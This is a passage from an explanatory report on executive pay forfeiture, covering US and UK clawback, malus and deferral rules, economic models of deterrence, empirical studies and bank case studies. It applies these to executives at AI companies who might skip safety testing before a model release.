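The SEC has been moving towards lighter rules on executive pay, though mostly on disclosure. *Relaxing Rules* (Grogan-Fenn, 2025) reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, called the disclosure requirements a "Frankenstein patchwork of rules" at a public discussion the agency held in June 2025. Mark Uyeda, one of the two commissioners who had voted against Rule 10D-1, said the scope and effects of the clawback rules may have increased uncertainty. Goodwin's *SEC Submits Executive Compensation Disclosure Rulemaking for OIRA Review* (2026) reports that several panellists also described significant difficulties with mandatory clawback.

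On 13 November 2026 the SEC published a proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform*. Companies would no longer tick boxes on the cover of their annual report to show whether they had corrected an accounting error and whether the correction required them to consider recovering pay. They would also disclose less about how they applied their clawback policies. The duty to recover pay would not change, according to both the SEC's announcement, in Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026), and Akin's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026).

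Other parts of the proposal may matter more for AI companies. Most companies would have to publish individual pay figures only for the chief executive and chief financial officer. They now typically publish them for five or more executives. Rule 10D-1 would still cover the other executive officers, but outsiders could no longer see how much pay most of them stood to lose. According to Akin, the SEC would also abolish the separate disclosure on risks that a company's pay practices create. The SEC estimates that the whole proposal would save companies about $1.64 billion a year, and says it would keep the information material to investors.

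The current requirements remain in force. Morrison Foerster calculates in *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) that if the SEC adopts its proposed disclosure reforms in 2027, calendar-year companies would first have to follow them in 2029. A separate proposal from May 2026 would let about 81 percent of public companies disclose much less about executive pay, according to the firm. The SEC could not abolish mandatory recovery by itself, because Congress required it in the Dodd-Frank Act.

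### The bank rule that regulators never finished

Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act also required six federal agencies, including the Federal Reserve and the SEC, to write joint rules against pay that encourages inappropriate risks at financial firms with assets of $1 billion or more. Congress gave them nine months. They published a first proposal in 2011 and a much more detailed one in 2016.

The 2016 proposal resembled the UK system. The largest firms, with assets of at least $250 billion, would have had to defer 60 percent of senior executives' annual incentive pay for at least four years. They would have had to consider malus after a material failure of risk management, among other triggers. Awards would have needed a clawback clause lasting seven years after vesting, so the final instalment of a four-year deferral would have stayed recoverable for 11 years. The UK's seven years run from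 the award. But the proposal's clawback triggers were narrower than the UK's, covering only fraud, deliberate misrepresentation, and misconduct that caused significant financial or reputational harm. The clause would have allowed firms to recover pay but not required them to.

In May 2024 several of the agencies proposed the 2016 text again, along with possible changes. The Federal Reserve and the SEC did not join them, although the agencies have to act together. In March 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation withdrew its approval of the 2024 proposal. The US still has no final rule under section 956. A final rule would apply only to financial firms, but it would give US companies a domestic model for linking pay to failures of risk management.

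### The Justice Department's pilot

In March 2023, the Justice Department began a three-year pilot that rewarded companies for recovering pay. It covered companies that settled criminal cases with the department's Criminal Division. A company could try to recover pay from employees involved in the wrongdoing and from supervisors who knew about it or deliberately ignored it. The company could keep whatever it recovered, and prosecutors would reduce its fine by the same amount.

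Suppose a company faces a $100 million fine and recovers $2 million from the employees responsible. Its fine falls to $98 million and it keeps the $2 million, leaving it $4 million better off than if it had done nothing. If it tries in good faith and fails, prosecutors can still reduce the fine by up to a quarter of the amount it sought, or $500,000 here. That lowers the cost of attempting a clawback that might fail in court. The pilot also required companies that settled to build compliance standards into their pay systems.

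The reward was small in the first cases. Albemarle, a chemicals company, paid more than $218 million to settle a foreign bribery case in September 2023 and received a reduction of $763,453 for bonuses it had withheld. SAP, a German software company, received a reduction of $109,141 in a bribery settlement the following January. Both had withheld bonuses instead of reclaiming money already paid, which suggests that even a double reward does not make clawback as attractive as withholding. The pilot also applied only to criminal cases, so a reckless model release that broke no criminal law would not have qualified.

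### Policies that go further than the law

Companies can adopt broader policies voluntarily. The insurer American International Group (AIG) did so in 2013, after a government rescue that reached $182 billion. Insurance Journal reports that AIG's policy let it recover executives' bonuses and equity awards after a restatement, a failure of risk management or an act that damaged its reputation.

AIG's policy avoids both main limits of Rule 10D-1. It covers equity awards whether or not they are tied to a financial target, and its triggers include failures that don't change the accounts. At an AI company, similar wording could cover RSUs that vest with service. A serious breach of the company's safety framework (its published rules for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results) could count as a failure of risk management.

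A voluntary policy also leaves more to the board's judgement. Rule 10D-1 requires a company to recover a calculable amount, whereas under a voluntary policy covering risk-management failures, directors have to judge whether a failure occurred, who was responsible and how much each person should lose. Those directors may have approved the decision that went wrong.

AIG's policy can also cover as little as the year before the triggering event, which is short for slow-moving risks. AIG had largely stopped selling insurance-like contracts on risky mortgage debt by early 2006, but losses on them nearly bankrupted it in September 2008. A board that used only the one-year minimum could not have recovered the bonuses executives received while AIG was selling most of those contracts.

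## How much pay must be at risk, and for how long

An executive who thinks only about money will skip a safeguard if she gains more by skipping it than she expects to lose. Forfeiture changes her decision only if:

p(T) × q × D > G

G is her private gain from skipping the safeguard, and D is the pay she could lose. T is the number of years the company can hold that pay back. p(T) is the chance that the lapse is discovered within T years, and q is the chance that the company then takes the pay.

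Suppose a round of safety tests would delay a model's release, and releasing on time is worth $5 million to the executive in charge. She has $20 million of unvested pay. If the lapse comes to light, there is an even chance that she loses all of it, so q is 0.5. Lapses surface at a constant rate of 15 percent a year, which means:

p(T) = 1 − exp(−0.15T)

If the company holds her pay for four years, the lapse has a 45 percent chance of being discovered before she is paid. Her expected loss is 0.45 × 0.5 × $20 million, or about $4.5 million, so she still does better by skipping the tests. Over seven years the chance rises to 65 percent and her expected loss to about $6.5 million, so she does better by running them. The break-even point is about 4.6 years.

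These numbers are illustrative. UK regulators found that 70 percent of lapses at banks surfaced within four years. If lapses at AI companies surfaced as fast, her expected loss would be $7 million and a four-year deferral would be enough.

### Instalments and reluctant boards

The calculation assumes that all $20 million vests on the last day. Vesting in instalments lowers her expected loss.

| How the $20 million vests | Expected loss from malus |
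|---|---|
| All after 4 years | $4.5 million |
| Equal instalments in years 1 to 4 | $3.0 million |
| All after 7 years | $6.5 million |
| Equal instalments in years 1 to 7 | $4.3 million |
| Equal instalments in years 3 to 7 | $5.2 million |

For higher-paid senior managers at UK banks, the 2025 reform replaced instalments in years 3 to 7 with instalments in years 1 to 4. In this example, a scheme that barely works under the old schedule fails under the new one. Clawback would add to the expected loss, but with a lower q.

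Suppose the board is reluctant to punish senior people, so q falls to 0.25. If all the pay vests after seven years, her expected loss halves to about $3.3 million. A longer deferral cannot fix this, because even if the lapse were certain to surface, she would expect to lose only $5 million, which is no more than she gains. The company would have to raise the pay at risk to at least $31 million over seven years. A low q is realistic for senior staff, since UK banks have often left senior managers' pay alone.

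### When the gain comes from shares she already owns

The executive's gain may be much larger than a bonus. Suppose she is a founder with $10 billion of vested shares, and an early release raises their value by 1 percent. G is then $100 million, so the threat of losing $20 million would not deter her even if discovery and forfeiture were certain. With q at 0.5 and a seven-year deferral, she would need about $308 million at risk.

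That is only about 3 percent of her stake, so she could afford to put it at risk. But malus cannot be applied to shares she already owns, so the company would need a clawback right over some of them, or her agreement to make them forfeitable again.

Her stake might also deter her without any forfeiture. If news of the lapse would cut the share price by 5 percent, she would lose $500 million, and a 65 percent chance of that outweighs a $100 million gain. But this deters her only if she still holds the shares when the news breaks and if investors care about the lapse, which they may not if the harm falls mainly on outsiders.

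D also has an upper limit, because nobody can lose more than they have. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed this limit for people who cause accidents. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, and so will take too little care. Similarly, a $200 million penalty has no more effect on an executive than a $20 million one if the company can take only $20 million.

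A company could instead require anyone who approves releases to keep a minimum sum at risk. Shavell (2005) examined a similar requirement, that people hold a minimum amount of assets before they can do something dangerous. This discourages people who would otherwise take part too readily, but it can also exclude careful people who have less money. At an AI company, it could leave release decisions to the people who have been there longest and become richest.

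### What waiting costs

A longer deferral has a drawback, because people value money less if they have to wait for it. Suppose the executive discounts future pay at 10 percent a year and the company does not discount it at all. If her $20 million vests in seven years, it is worth only $9.9 million to her today. The benefit of skipping the tests comes now, so she weighs it against a smaller loss.

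| All pay vests after | Chance the lapse has surfaced | Expected loss, in today's value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 45% | $3.0 million |
| 7 years | 65% | $3.2 million |
| 10 years | 78% | $2.9 million |

None of these outweighs $5 million. To restore the full deterrent at seven years, the company would have to promise her about $40 million. After about six years, each extra year weakens the deterrent, because the award loses value to her faster than the chance of discovery rises.

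Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp turned this trade-off into a general theory of when to pay people whose work takes years to judge in *Only Time Will Tell* (2021). In the basic model, from their 2019 working paper, an employee makes one hidden choice between careful and careless work, and evidence about that choice arrives over time. She is more impatient than the company, which can refuse to pay her but cannot fine her. The company always keeps its promises about pay.

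The best scheme then pays her only if the record on the payment date is the one that most strongly suggests careful work, such as several years without a failure. If she earns more than she needs to stay, the company should wait until:

growth rate of the evidence = her discount rate − the company's discount rate

In the example, the evidence grows in line with p(T), the chance of discovery, because that chance measures how well the company can tell a careful executive from a careless one. The best time to pay the executive is therefore after 6.1 years if she discounts at 10 percent, 9.2 years at 5 percent and 3.7 years at 20 percent. The right deferral period depends heavily on her discount rate, which companies can only guess.

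If competitors want to hire her, their offers set the total value of her pay, and the company should delay payment only as long as it needs to make careful work worthwhile for her. Suppose her pay must be worth $20 million to her today, and discovery always leads to forfeiture. A 25 percent chance of discovery is then enough to offset her $5 million gain, and the chance reaches that level in just under two years.

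The basic model assumes the executive does not mind risk. If she does, the company should spread payments over more dates and set a higher standard for the later ones.

### Why a long mandatory deferral can reduce care

A company choosing its own deferral period can stop lengthening it once the costs outweigh the benefits, but a regulator might require a longer one. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022), by the same three economists, studies how such a requirement affects the care bank managers take.

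The model's central assumption is that shareholders design the manager's pay and want less care than society does, because they expect the government to rescue the bank's lenders if it fails. The manager chooses once how much effort to put into managing risk. More effort lowers the bank's chance of failing in every later year, and the only evidence of her choice is whether the bank has failed. Shareholders can pay her a salary, a bonus if the bank survives to a set date, or both. The regulator bans bonuses before a minimum date but does not restrict salaries.

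The ban makes it more expensive to reward any level of care, much like a tax. Shareholders respond by changing the rest of the executive's pay, so the result depends on which level of care becomes relatively more expensive to reward.

A rule requiring moderate deferral reliably increases care if the manager has good offers elsewhere. Those offers fix the total value of her pay, so shareholders can get more care only by paying her later. The rule most affects shareholders who wanted little care, because they would have paid her early. If the manager lacks such offers, shareholders could also get more care by paying a bigger bonus, and even a moderate deferral can reduce care. The outcome then depends on how quickly evidence about her work accumulates.

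In the model, a long enough deferral always reduces care, because more care requires a larger bonus, and a larger bonus costs more to delay. Suppose the rates of discovery and discounting are the same as before, and careful risk management is worth $15 million more to shareholders than lax management. With a four-year deferral, shareholders need a bonus worth $10 million to the manager to get careful work, or $2 million to get lax work. With a 15-year deferral, bonuses worth half as much are enough, because a longer record is better evidence. But each dollar the bonus is worth to her costs shareholders $4.48, up from $1.49. The extra cost of getting careful work therefore rises from about $12 million to about $18 million, which is more than the $15 million shareholders gain from it.

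| Minimum deferral | Cost of the careful manager's bonus | Cost of the lax manager's bonus | Extra cost of care | What shareholders choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $14.9 million | $3.0 million | $11.9 million | Careful |
| 15 years | $22.6 million | $4.5 million | $18.1 million | Lax |

As the minimum deferral grows without limit, care in the model falls to zero.

Also requiring clawback of bonuses makes no difference in the model, because shareholders already cancel the bonus if the bank fails. When the deferral is long and the manager has good outside offers, shareholders replace part of her bonus with salary, which neither rule covers. Hoffmann and colleagues find that clawback has an effect only if it also applies to salary. They also find that a cap on bonuses, like the EU's, makes the manager less careful, because careful work requires larger bonuses.

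This is a serious objection to very long deferrals, but it does not show that seven years is too long, because the model gives no general figure for when deferral starts to backfire. The model also assumes that shareholders work out the cheapest way to get the care they want, and real boards probably set pay less precisely than that.

Parts of the model fit AI companies well. Their shareholders may also want less care than society does if harm falls on outsiders, and Hoffmann and colleagues argue that the source of this conflict does not change their main results. Moderate deferral works best when employees have good offers elsewhere, as many senior AI researchers do. But a rule that covered only some forms of pay would encourage companies to shift pay into the others, such as salary or shares that vest immediately.

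In a 2021 summary of the paper, Hoffmann and colleagues describe bad pay contracts as a symptom and recommend addressing the cause first. For banks, that means making shareholders put up more of their own money. The closest equivalent for AI companies would probably be making them pay for the harm they cause, so that shareholders have a reason to reward executives for being careful.

### Paying executives partly in debt

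Another approach is to change the form of executives' pay instead of its timing, by paying them partly in the company's debt. Limited liability can make a gamble attractive to shareholders because lenders bear some of the losses, but an executive who is also a lender has a reason to care about those losses.

In the earlier gamble, a company with $100 million of assets and $90 million of debt could end up with assets of either $115 million or $80 million. An executive with 1 percent of the shares prefers to gamble. Now suppose she also holds 1 percent of the debt.

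| Her holding | Play safe | Gamble, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the shares | $100,000 | $125,000 |
| 1% of the debt | $900,000 | $850,000 |
| Total | $1,000,000 | $975,000 |

She now prefers to play safe. In fact, anything above 0.5 percent of the debt would be enough to change her mind.

*Inside Debt* (Edmans and Liu, 2011) makes the general case for paying executives partly in debt. It concludes that giving an executive equal percentages of the company's debt and shares is usually inefficient. Most companies should lean towards shares, which give executives more reason to work hard, unless bankruptcy is likely or the executive's effort would raise what lenders recover in bankruptcy.

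A cash bonus for avoiding bankruptcy is a simpler alternative, but it stops working once bankruptcy looks inevitable. Edmans and Liu argue, according to the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton, that the executive loses that bonus whether lenders recover 80 cents on the dollar or 10. If she holds the company's debt, she still has a reason to preserve what is left. After its government rescue, AIG introduced bonus units that took 80 percent of their value from the company's junior debt and the rest from its shares.

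Many executives already hold a form of debt, because a pension or a deferred cash bonus is a promise that the company will pay them later. *Inside Debt and Bank Risk* (2016) notes that these promises are unsecured, so if the company defaults, executives must claim their money alongside other unsecured creditors. But the promises protect lenders only if executives cannot withdraw the money early. *Inside Debt and the Design of Corporate Debt Contracts* reports that lenders accept lower interest when executives can withdraw this money only after the company is due to repay its outside debts. *Abandon ship* finds that in bad times managers have an incentive to weaken the link between their deferred pay and the company's shares, and that those who do take more risk.

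Debt-like pay is a weaker remedy for AI companies. In Edmans and Liu's model, shares are better suited to young, growing companies, whose value depends on taking risks. Debt also loses little value until a company might fail to repay it, so a highly valued AI company could pay victims billions of dollars without much reducing the value of the debt it owes its executives. And if victims have no legal claim against the company, the harm may not reduce that value at all.

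### Why forfeiture has to come before the disaster

Forfeiture matters least after the worst failures, because the executive's unvested shares may already be worthless. If a failure cuts the share price by a fraction s, then:

extra loss from malus = D × (1 − s)

An executive with $20 million of unvested shares loses the full $20 million to malus if the share price does not move, but only $2 million if it falls by 90 percent. If the company collapses, as Lehman did, cancelling the top executives' remaining shares is no punishment because the shares are already worthless. Clawback could still have reached the money Lehman's executives had taken out earlier, but the bankrupt company or its creditors would have had to pursue them for it.

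Taking back pay only after a disaster is a weak deterrent, even if the shares keep their value, because disasters are rare. Suppose skipping the safety tests raises the chance of a disaster within seven years from 1 percent to 2 percent. If the executive forfeits her pay only after a disaster, skipping the tests raises her expected loss by 1 percent of $20 million, or $200,000. She would need more than $500 million at risk to outweigh her $5 million gain. If she forfeits pay for skipping the tests, whether or not a disaster follows, her expected loss is the original $6.5 million.

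Shavell found the same difference between two kinds of legal liability. Under strict liability, people pay for any accident they cause, so taking care only makes payment less likely. Under a negligence rule, they pay nothing if they took proper care. A negligence rule therefore gives people a stronger reason to be careful, and can make them take proper care even when they could not pay for all the harm they might cause. For forfeiture to work the same way, the company must define proper care in advance, for example as completing the tests in its safety framework.

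Someone must also find the lapse before it causes visible harm. Audits and reliable test records therefore partly substitute for long deferral. In the formula for p(T), doubling the yearly rate of discovery has the same effect as doubling the number of years. At a rate of 30 percent, a four-year deferral gives an expected loss of $7 million without making the executive wait longer for her pay.

Forfeiture also gives her a reason to hide a lapse once it has happened. In the seven-year example, she expects to lose $6.5 million if she stays silent. If she reports the lapse and there is still a 50% chance that the board takes all $20 million, she expects to lose $10 million, so she is better off hiding it. The company could promise to take a fixed $6 million from anyone who reports a lapse promptly. Reporting would then cost her less than staying silent, but still more than the $5 million she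 gained by skipping the tests.

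## What happened when pay was withheld or recovered

US companies have rarely taken pay back from executives, even when their own policies allowed it. *Where are the Clawbacks?* (Christensen, Gabrielsen and Peterson, 2020) examined 6,736 restatements from 2004 to 2019, searching annual reports and other filings for any sign that the company recovered pay within two years of the restatement. It linked only 15 restatements to a recovery. There were 11 recoveries in total, because some companies had restated more than once. The median recovery was $239,349, just under 7 percent of the relevant pay.

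Many restatements correct honest errors, and before Rule 10D-1 most companies had no duty to recover pay after them. But about 500 of the restatements involved alleged fraud or an SEC investigation. Companies recovered pay after only about six of these (1.2 percent), and the SEC recovered pay in another 24 cases.

Clawbacks could be rare because the policies deter executives from misreporting, so a low count does not prove that the policies fail. But deterrence cannot explain a failure to recover pay after someone has apparently misreported. About 70 of the 500 suspicious restatements came from companies that already had a clawback policy, and most of those companies recovered nothing.

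Christensen and colleagues checked whether boards were punishing executives in ways other than recovering pay. The pay of chief executives and finance chiefs did not fall after restatements with alleged misconduct, so boards did not seem to be cutting it quietly. Dismissal is a more plausible substitute, since it avoids a legal fight over which pay was undeserved. None of the 15 restatements with a recovery coincided with a dismissal, but boards dismissed so few executives after restatements that one would expect roughly none among 15 anyway. The link between recovery and dismissal also disappeared in misconduct cases alone.

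### The first recoveries under Rule 10D-1

Rule 10D-1 takes most of this decision away from boards, so recoveries should become more common. University of Colorado Boulder's *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting—not executive pay* (2025) reports that only a handful of companies had disclosed a recovery two years after they had to adopt their policies. The department store chain Macy's recovered $600,000 of executive bonuses in April 2025, after misclassifying more than $150 million of delivery expenses over three years.

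The same article describes a working paper by Dambra, Pawliczek and Schonberger that compares companies that had no clawback policy before the rule with companies that already had one, using data from 2019 to 2024. The newly covered companies hired more accountants, paid higher audit fees and published their results faster. Their share prices rose about 1 to 2 percent around the SEC's main announcements.

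This is better evidence of cause and effect than most research on clawbacks, because the newly covered companies did not choose the policy. But they had earlier chosen not to adopt one, so they may have differed in other ways from companies that had. It is also too early to know whether their accounts became more accurate, since errors from these years may not surface for several more years.

In *Clawback Policies Beyond Compliance* (2024), a survey by the pay consultancy FW Cook, 80 percent of large companies reported having broader clawback provisions than the SEC requires. Boards can still choose whether to enforce those broader provisions, as they could under the older policies.

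### Does malus make people more careful?

The cleanest test of malus is a laboratory experiment run by economists at the Bank of England and a psychologist at the London School of Economics. Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2019), in *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?*, first asked participants to invest an imaginary inheritance in one of six assets, to see how much risk they would take with their own money. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three bonus schemes and asked them to invest for an imaginary bank:

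- A proportional bonus rose with the investment's return, with no penalty for a loss.
- A capped bonus worked the same way up to a maximum.
- A bonus with malus was payable only if the investment also avoided a loss in the following period.

Participants with the proportional bonus took more risk than they had with their own money, and they chose high-risk assets more often than those with malus or a cap. In a separate task, participants could do tedious sums to uncover more investment options, and malus did better than the cap. The researchers' conference poster, *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choices*, gives the figures.

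| Bonus scheme | Average sums attempted | Share who attempted none |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 11.5 | 8.8% |
| Capped | 8.8 | 19.3% |
| With malus | 10.3 | 6.8% |

Malus stopped working when participants received no bonus unless their return beat a high target. All three groups then took more risk, and the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. Someone just below a target has little to lose from a gamble, because she would get no bonus anyway.

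In a follow-up with 253 participants, Harris, Tanaka and Soane tied the bonus to beating other participants. People took more risk than when only their own results counted, and malus again had a much weaker effect. They took less risk when the bonus also required their team to avoid a loss.

Because participants were randomly assigned to the bonus schemes, the schemes caused these differences. The stakes were small, though, and participants learned the outcome quickly, whereas a banker may wait years. The result about targets is probably the most useful for AI companies. If an executive's award depends on releasing a model before a competitor does, adding malus may change her behaviour much less than the size of the malus suggests.

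#### The UK pay code of 2010

The main study of real banks, Kleymenova and Tuna's *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (2021), compared UK banks with other UK companies before and after the UK introduced its Remuneration Code in 2010. The code made banks defer at least half of bonuses for at least three years. An earlier version of the study covered 2,470 executives at 532 companies from 2006 to 2012, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Does Limiting Bankers' Pay Work?* (2016).

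Kleymenova and Tuna measured systemic risk, which is how much a company adds to, or suffers from, trouble across the financial system. It rose after 2010 for both groups, but less for the banks. At most, then, the code limited how much riskier the banks became.

Investors seem to have welcomed the code. The earlier version of the study found that the shares of affected financial companies rose 5 percent in the three days around the code's announcement. This counts slightly against the theory that shareholders want less care than society does, although investors may just have been relieved that the rules were not harsher.

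Banks were also changing for other reasons. Governments and regulators were making them hold more capital and supervising them more closely, and the recent crisis had affected banks quite differently from most other companies. Yerramilli (2025), in a presentation to a US bank regulator's research conference, points to confounding effects around the 2010 code. The result is consistent with deferral reducing risk, but the other changes at banks in those years could explain some or all of it.

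#### Clawbacks and risk outside banking

*Clawback Provisions and Firm Risk* (Babenko, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) found that the share prices of companies with clawback provisions became less volatile, partly because those companies invested and borrowed more conservatively. Companies that are already cautious may be more likely to adopt clawbacks, so the paper used several statistical methods to reduce this source of bias. These methods can't rule it out as random assignment would.

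A steadier share price is also an imperfect sign of safety, because it reflects only the risks to shareholders.

### Voluntary clawbacks and what managers did instead

Most US research before Rule 10D-1 looked at companies that adopted clawbacks by choice. Chan, Chen, Chen and Yu found in 2012 that these companies were less likely to misstate their accounts after adopting the policy than before. They concluded that clawbacks led to "real improvements in reporting integrity" and were not just a signal to investors (quoted in a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, HKUST, 2012). *Does Voluntary Adoption of a Clawback Provision Improve Financial Reporting Quality?* (deHaan, Hodge and Shevlin, 2013) also found fewer misstatements. In both studies, share prices responded more strongly to adopters' reported profits, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

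However, the companies that adopted clawbacks were larger and more profitable than those that did not, and had more independent boards. Researchers deal with this by pairing each adopter with a similar company that had no clawback, but they can match only on what they can measure. A board that adopts a clawback because it has decided to clean up the company's accounting might have achieved the same improvement without one.

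A second problem is that fewer restatements could mean either that accounts improved or that companies admitted fewer errors. An executive who could lose pay after a restatement has a reason to avoid announcing one, even if the accounts are wrong. Denis made this criticism in 2012 and added that auditors may have looked less hard for errors at companies with clawbacks. Audit fees fell after companies adopted clawbacks voluntarily, but rose at companies newly covered by Rule 10D-1.

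#### Cutting research to meet a profit target

Managers can raise reported profit by adjusting accounting estimates, for example by assuming that fewer customers will fail to pay. This can lead to a restatement and so to a clawback. They can also raise this year's profit without breaking any accounting rule by cutting spending, such as research or advertising, though this may damage the business later.

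*Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2015) tested whether clawbacks led managers to switch between these two kinds of earnings management. It matched 236 companies that had adopted clawbacks with 236 similar ones that had not, using data from 2000 to 2009. The table gives simple averages as a share of company assets. Discretionary spending covers research, advertising and general overheads, measured against the industry norm.

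| | Adopters, before | Adopters, after | Matched companies, before | Matched companies, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting adjustments that raised profit | 7.4% | 5.5% | 7.6% | 7.4% |
| Discretionary spending above the industry norm | 2.8% | −0.9% | 5.2% | 4.5% |

Adopters adjusted their accounts less and cut their spending more, while the matched companies changed little. Fifty-eight percent of adopters shifted from accounting adjustments to spending cuts, compared with 30 percent of the matched companies. Total manipulation of both types rose slightly after adoption, but the increase was only marginally statistically significant.

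The shift was concentrated in fast-growing companies and in those whose investors held shares only briefly, where missing a profit target is especially damaging. Companies that made these cuts had higher profits and share returns for a while, but the advantage was gone after three years.

These companies chose to adopt clawbacks too, so the adverse finding has the same weakness as the favourable ones. Chan and colleagues calculated that an unmeasured difference would have to change a company's odds of adopting a clawback more than fourfold to explain the result away. That makes the finding fairly robust. It is also plausible that people would avoid behaviour that costs them money and do more of whatever achieves the same end without the penalty.

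At an AI company, much of the budget for safety testing would count as discretionary spending. A clawback tied only to the financial accounts would not protect that budget, and could give an executive under pressure to report a profit another reason to cut it.

A study of large US companies from 2007 to 2013, described by the American Accounting Association, also found that finance chiefs' bonuses became 98 percent more sensitive to accounting results after a company adopted a clawback. Boards may have put more weight on the figures because they trusted them more, but this also gives finance chiefs a larger reward for improving those figures, including by cutting research.

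### Did executives demand more pay, or leave?

Executives who could lose their pay might be expected to ask for higher pay. Whether they get it seems to depend on the type of rule.

US clawbacks have had little visible effect on the level of pay. *Valuation Consequences of Clawback Provisions* (Iskandar-Datta and Jia, 2013) found that share prices rose when companies adopted clawbacks voluntarily, and found no evidence that chief executives' pay rose afterwards. Dambra and colleagues also found no increase in pay after Rule 10D-1, and no move away from performance-based pay. Schonberger had expected companies to weaken pay incentives, because boards had restructured pay after an earlier disclosure rule.

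Deferral may be different. Bank of England economists studied staff pay at six large UK banks and reported on Bank Underground, the Bank's staff blog, finding some evidence that deferral requirements raised total pay. The contrast makes sense because an executive covered by a US clawback loses only an overpayment, and only if the company restates its accounts, which is unlikely. Deferral makes every banker wait for their money, including those who do nothing wrong, so they all have a reason to want higher pay in return.

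Banks rearranged pay in response to the EU bonus cap. *Does the bonus cap work?* (Harris, Sakalauskaite and Tanaka, 2023) reports that when a UK banker's bonus came close to the cap of twice salary, the bank raised her salary faster and her bonus more slowly the following year. Her total pay grew about as fast as her colleagues'. Only about 4 percent of material risk takers with bonuses were that close to the cap in a given year.

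Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2018) found no evidence that the bonus cap made EU banks less risky, and several of their measures suggested that risk had increased. Yerramilli reports that senior managers' average pay in the UK has risen significantly since the country abolished its cap in 2023, mainly because of larger bonuses. Banks seem to have added the bonuses and kept most of the salaries, although one might have expected them to cut salaries again if they had raised them only to replace lost bonuses.

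There is more evidence about departures, but it is harder to interpret. Kleymenova and Tuna found that after the 2010 code, chief executives of UK banks were more likely to leave without being forced out than those of other UK companies. They regard this as a drawback of regulation, because banks lose people with specialised skills. But many chief executives had other reasons to leave a bank soon after a financial crisis.

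After the EU introduced its cap, turnover among chief executives rose mainly at poorly performing banks. Colonnello and colleagues found that raising salaries was enough to keep most other executives. Shareholders may have been happy to lose some of those who left. None of these studies shows that a bank's ability to recover pay, as distinct from deferral or a cap, caused executives to leave.

### Four banks that lost patience, or a court case

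Individual cases reveal something the statistics can't, which is how much time passed and who finally made the decision.

#### Wells Fargo

From 2011, staff at Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, opened as many as two million accounts without customers' permission because they were under heavy pressure to meet sales targets. The *Los Angeles Times* reported on that pressure in 2013. On 8 September 2016, two federal regulators and the city of Los Angeles announced penalties of $185 million.

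Nineteen days later, the bank's independent directors cancelled about $41 million of unvested shares held by John Stumpf, the chairman and chief executive, and about $19 million held by Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branch network. Stumpf retired in October. Few companies had used clawback provisions on a similar scale, although W. P. Carey School of Business' *Clawback provisions* (2016) reports that 80 percent of the large US companies in the S&P 500 had them by 2013.

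The directors then commissioned an investigation. In April 2017 they recovered a further $28 million from Stumpf, which the bank had paid him in March 2016, and cancelled about $47 million of share options that Tolstedt had not yet exercised. The recovery from Stumpf is a rare example of a large clawback of pay already received. It came about a year after the payment and about six years after the earliest of these accounts was opened.

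#### Goldman Sachs and 1MDB

Goldman Sachs arranged three bond sales in 2012 and 2013 that raised $6.5 billion for 1MDB, a Malaysian state investment fund. Officials and their associates stole much of the money, and Tim Leissner, a senior Goldman banker, later admitted conspiring to pay bribes. In October 2020 Goldman agreed to pay more than $2.9 billion to authorities in several countries.

Goldman's board announced on the same day that it would take back or withhold $174 million of pay. The total had three parts.

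| Who | Amount | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Three former employees directly implicated | $76 million | Malus and clawback |
| Five former senior executives | $67 million | Malus and clawback |
| Four current senior executives | $31 million | Smaller awards for 2020 |

The board described the affair as an institutional failure and reduced the pay of the current and former senior executives because of their positions. It did not accuse them of taking part in the crime or knowing about it. David Solomon, the chief executive, lost $10 million of his pay for 2020, seven years after the last bond sale and two years after he took the job. Of the four cases, this is the closest to the UK trigger for a failure of risk management, which also does not require personal fault.

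#### Barclays and Jes Staley

Jes Staley became chief executive of Barclays, a large UK bank, in December 2015. He first lost pay in 2018, when regulators fined him about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower, and Barclays took £500,000 off his 2016 bonus.

The second case was much larger. In October 2019 Staley approved a letter from Barclays to the FCA about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender. The FCA later concluded that the letter was misleading about how close the two men had been and when they were last in contact. Staley left in November 2021 after seeing the regulators' preliminary findings, and Barclays froze his unvested awards.

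On 12 October 2023 the FCA announced its decision to fine him £1.8 million and ban him from senior roles in finance. Barclays said the same day that he would lose £17.8 million of bonuses and share awards. He had not yet received any of it, so Barclays did not have to recover it. The forfeiture came four years after the letter. Without the freeze, some of the awards would have vested during those years under a typical deferral schedule.

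Staley challenged the FCA's decision. In 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban but reduced the fine to £1.1 million, taking into account the pay he had lost. The pay he forfeited under the bank's decision was almost ten times the original fine.

#### Credit Suisse

In March 2023 the Swiss government arranged an emergency sale of Credit Suisse, the country's second-largest bank, to its rival UBS. Two days after announcing the sale, the government suspended some of Credit Suisse's deferred bonuses. In May the finance ministry ordered the bank to cancel all outstanding bonuses for its top executives, half of those for the next level of management and a quarter for the level below that. About 1,000 people stood to lose a total of 50 to 60 million Swiss francs.

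None of this money had been paid out, so the order worked like malus, except that a government imposed it instead of the employer. The order also set each person's loss by rank, without deciding what that person had done. Some of the managers sued, and in 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the cuts were unlawful because they lacked a sufficient legal basis. The government could appeal.

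Credit Suisse's share price had already collapsed before the rescue, so cancelling deferred shares added little to what employees had lost.

### What prompts a board to act

The boards of Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs and Barclays announced their largest forfeitures within three weeks of a regulator publishing a penalty or settlement, and twice on the day of publication. In the Wells Fargo case, newspaper reports years earlier had not led to such forfeitures. Christensen and colleagues found a similar pattern in their much larger sample, where 13 of the 15 restatements followed by a recovery came after July 2009, when the SEC first brought a case based solely on section 304. Clawback policies were also becoming more common at the time, so the SEC may be only partly responsible for the recoveries.

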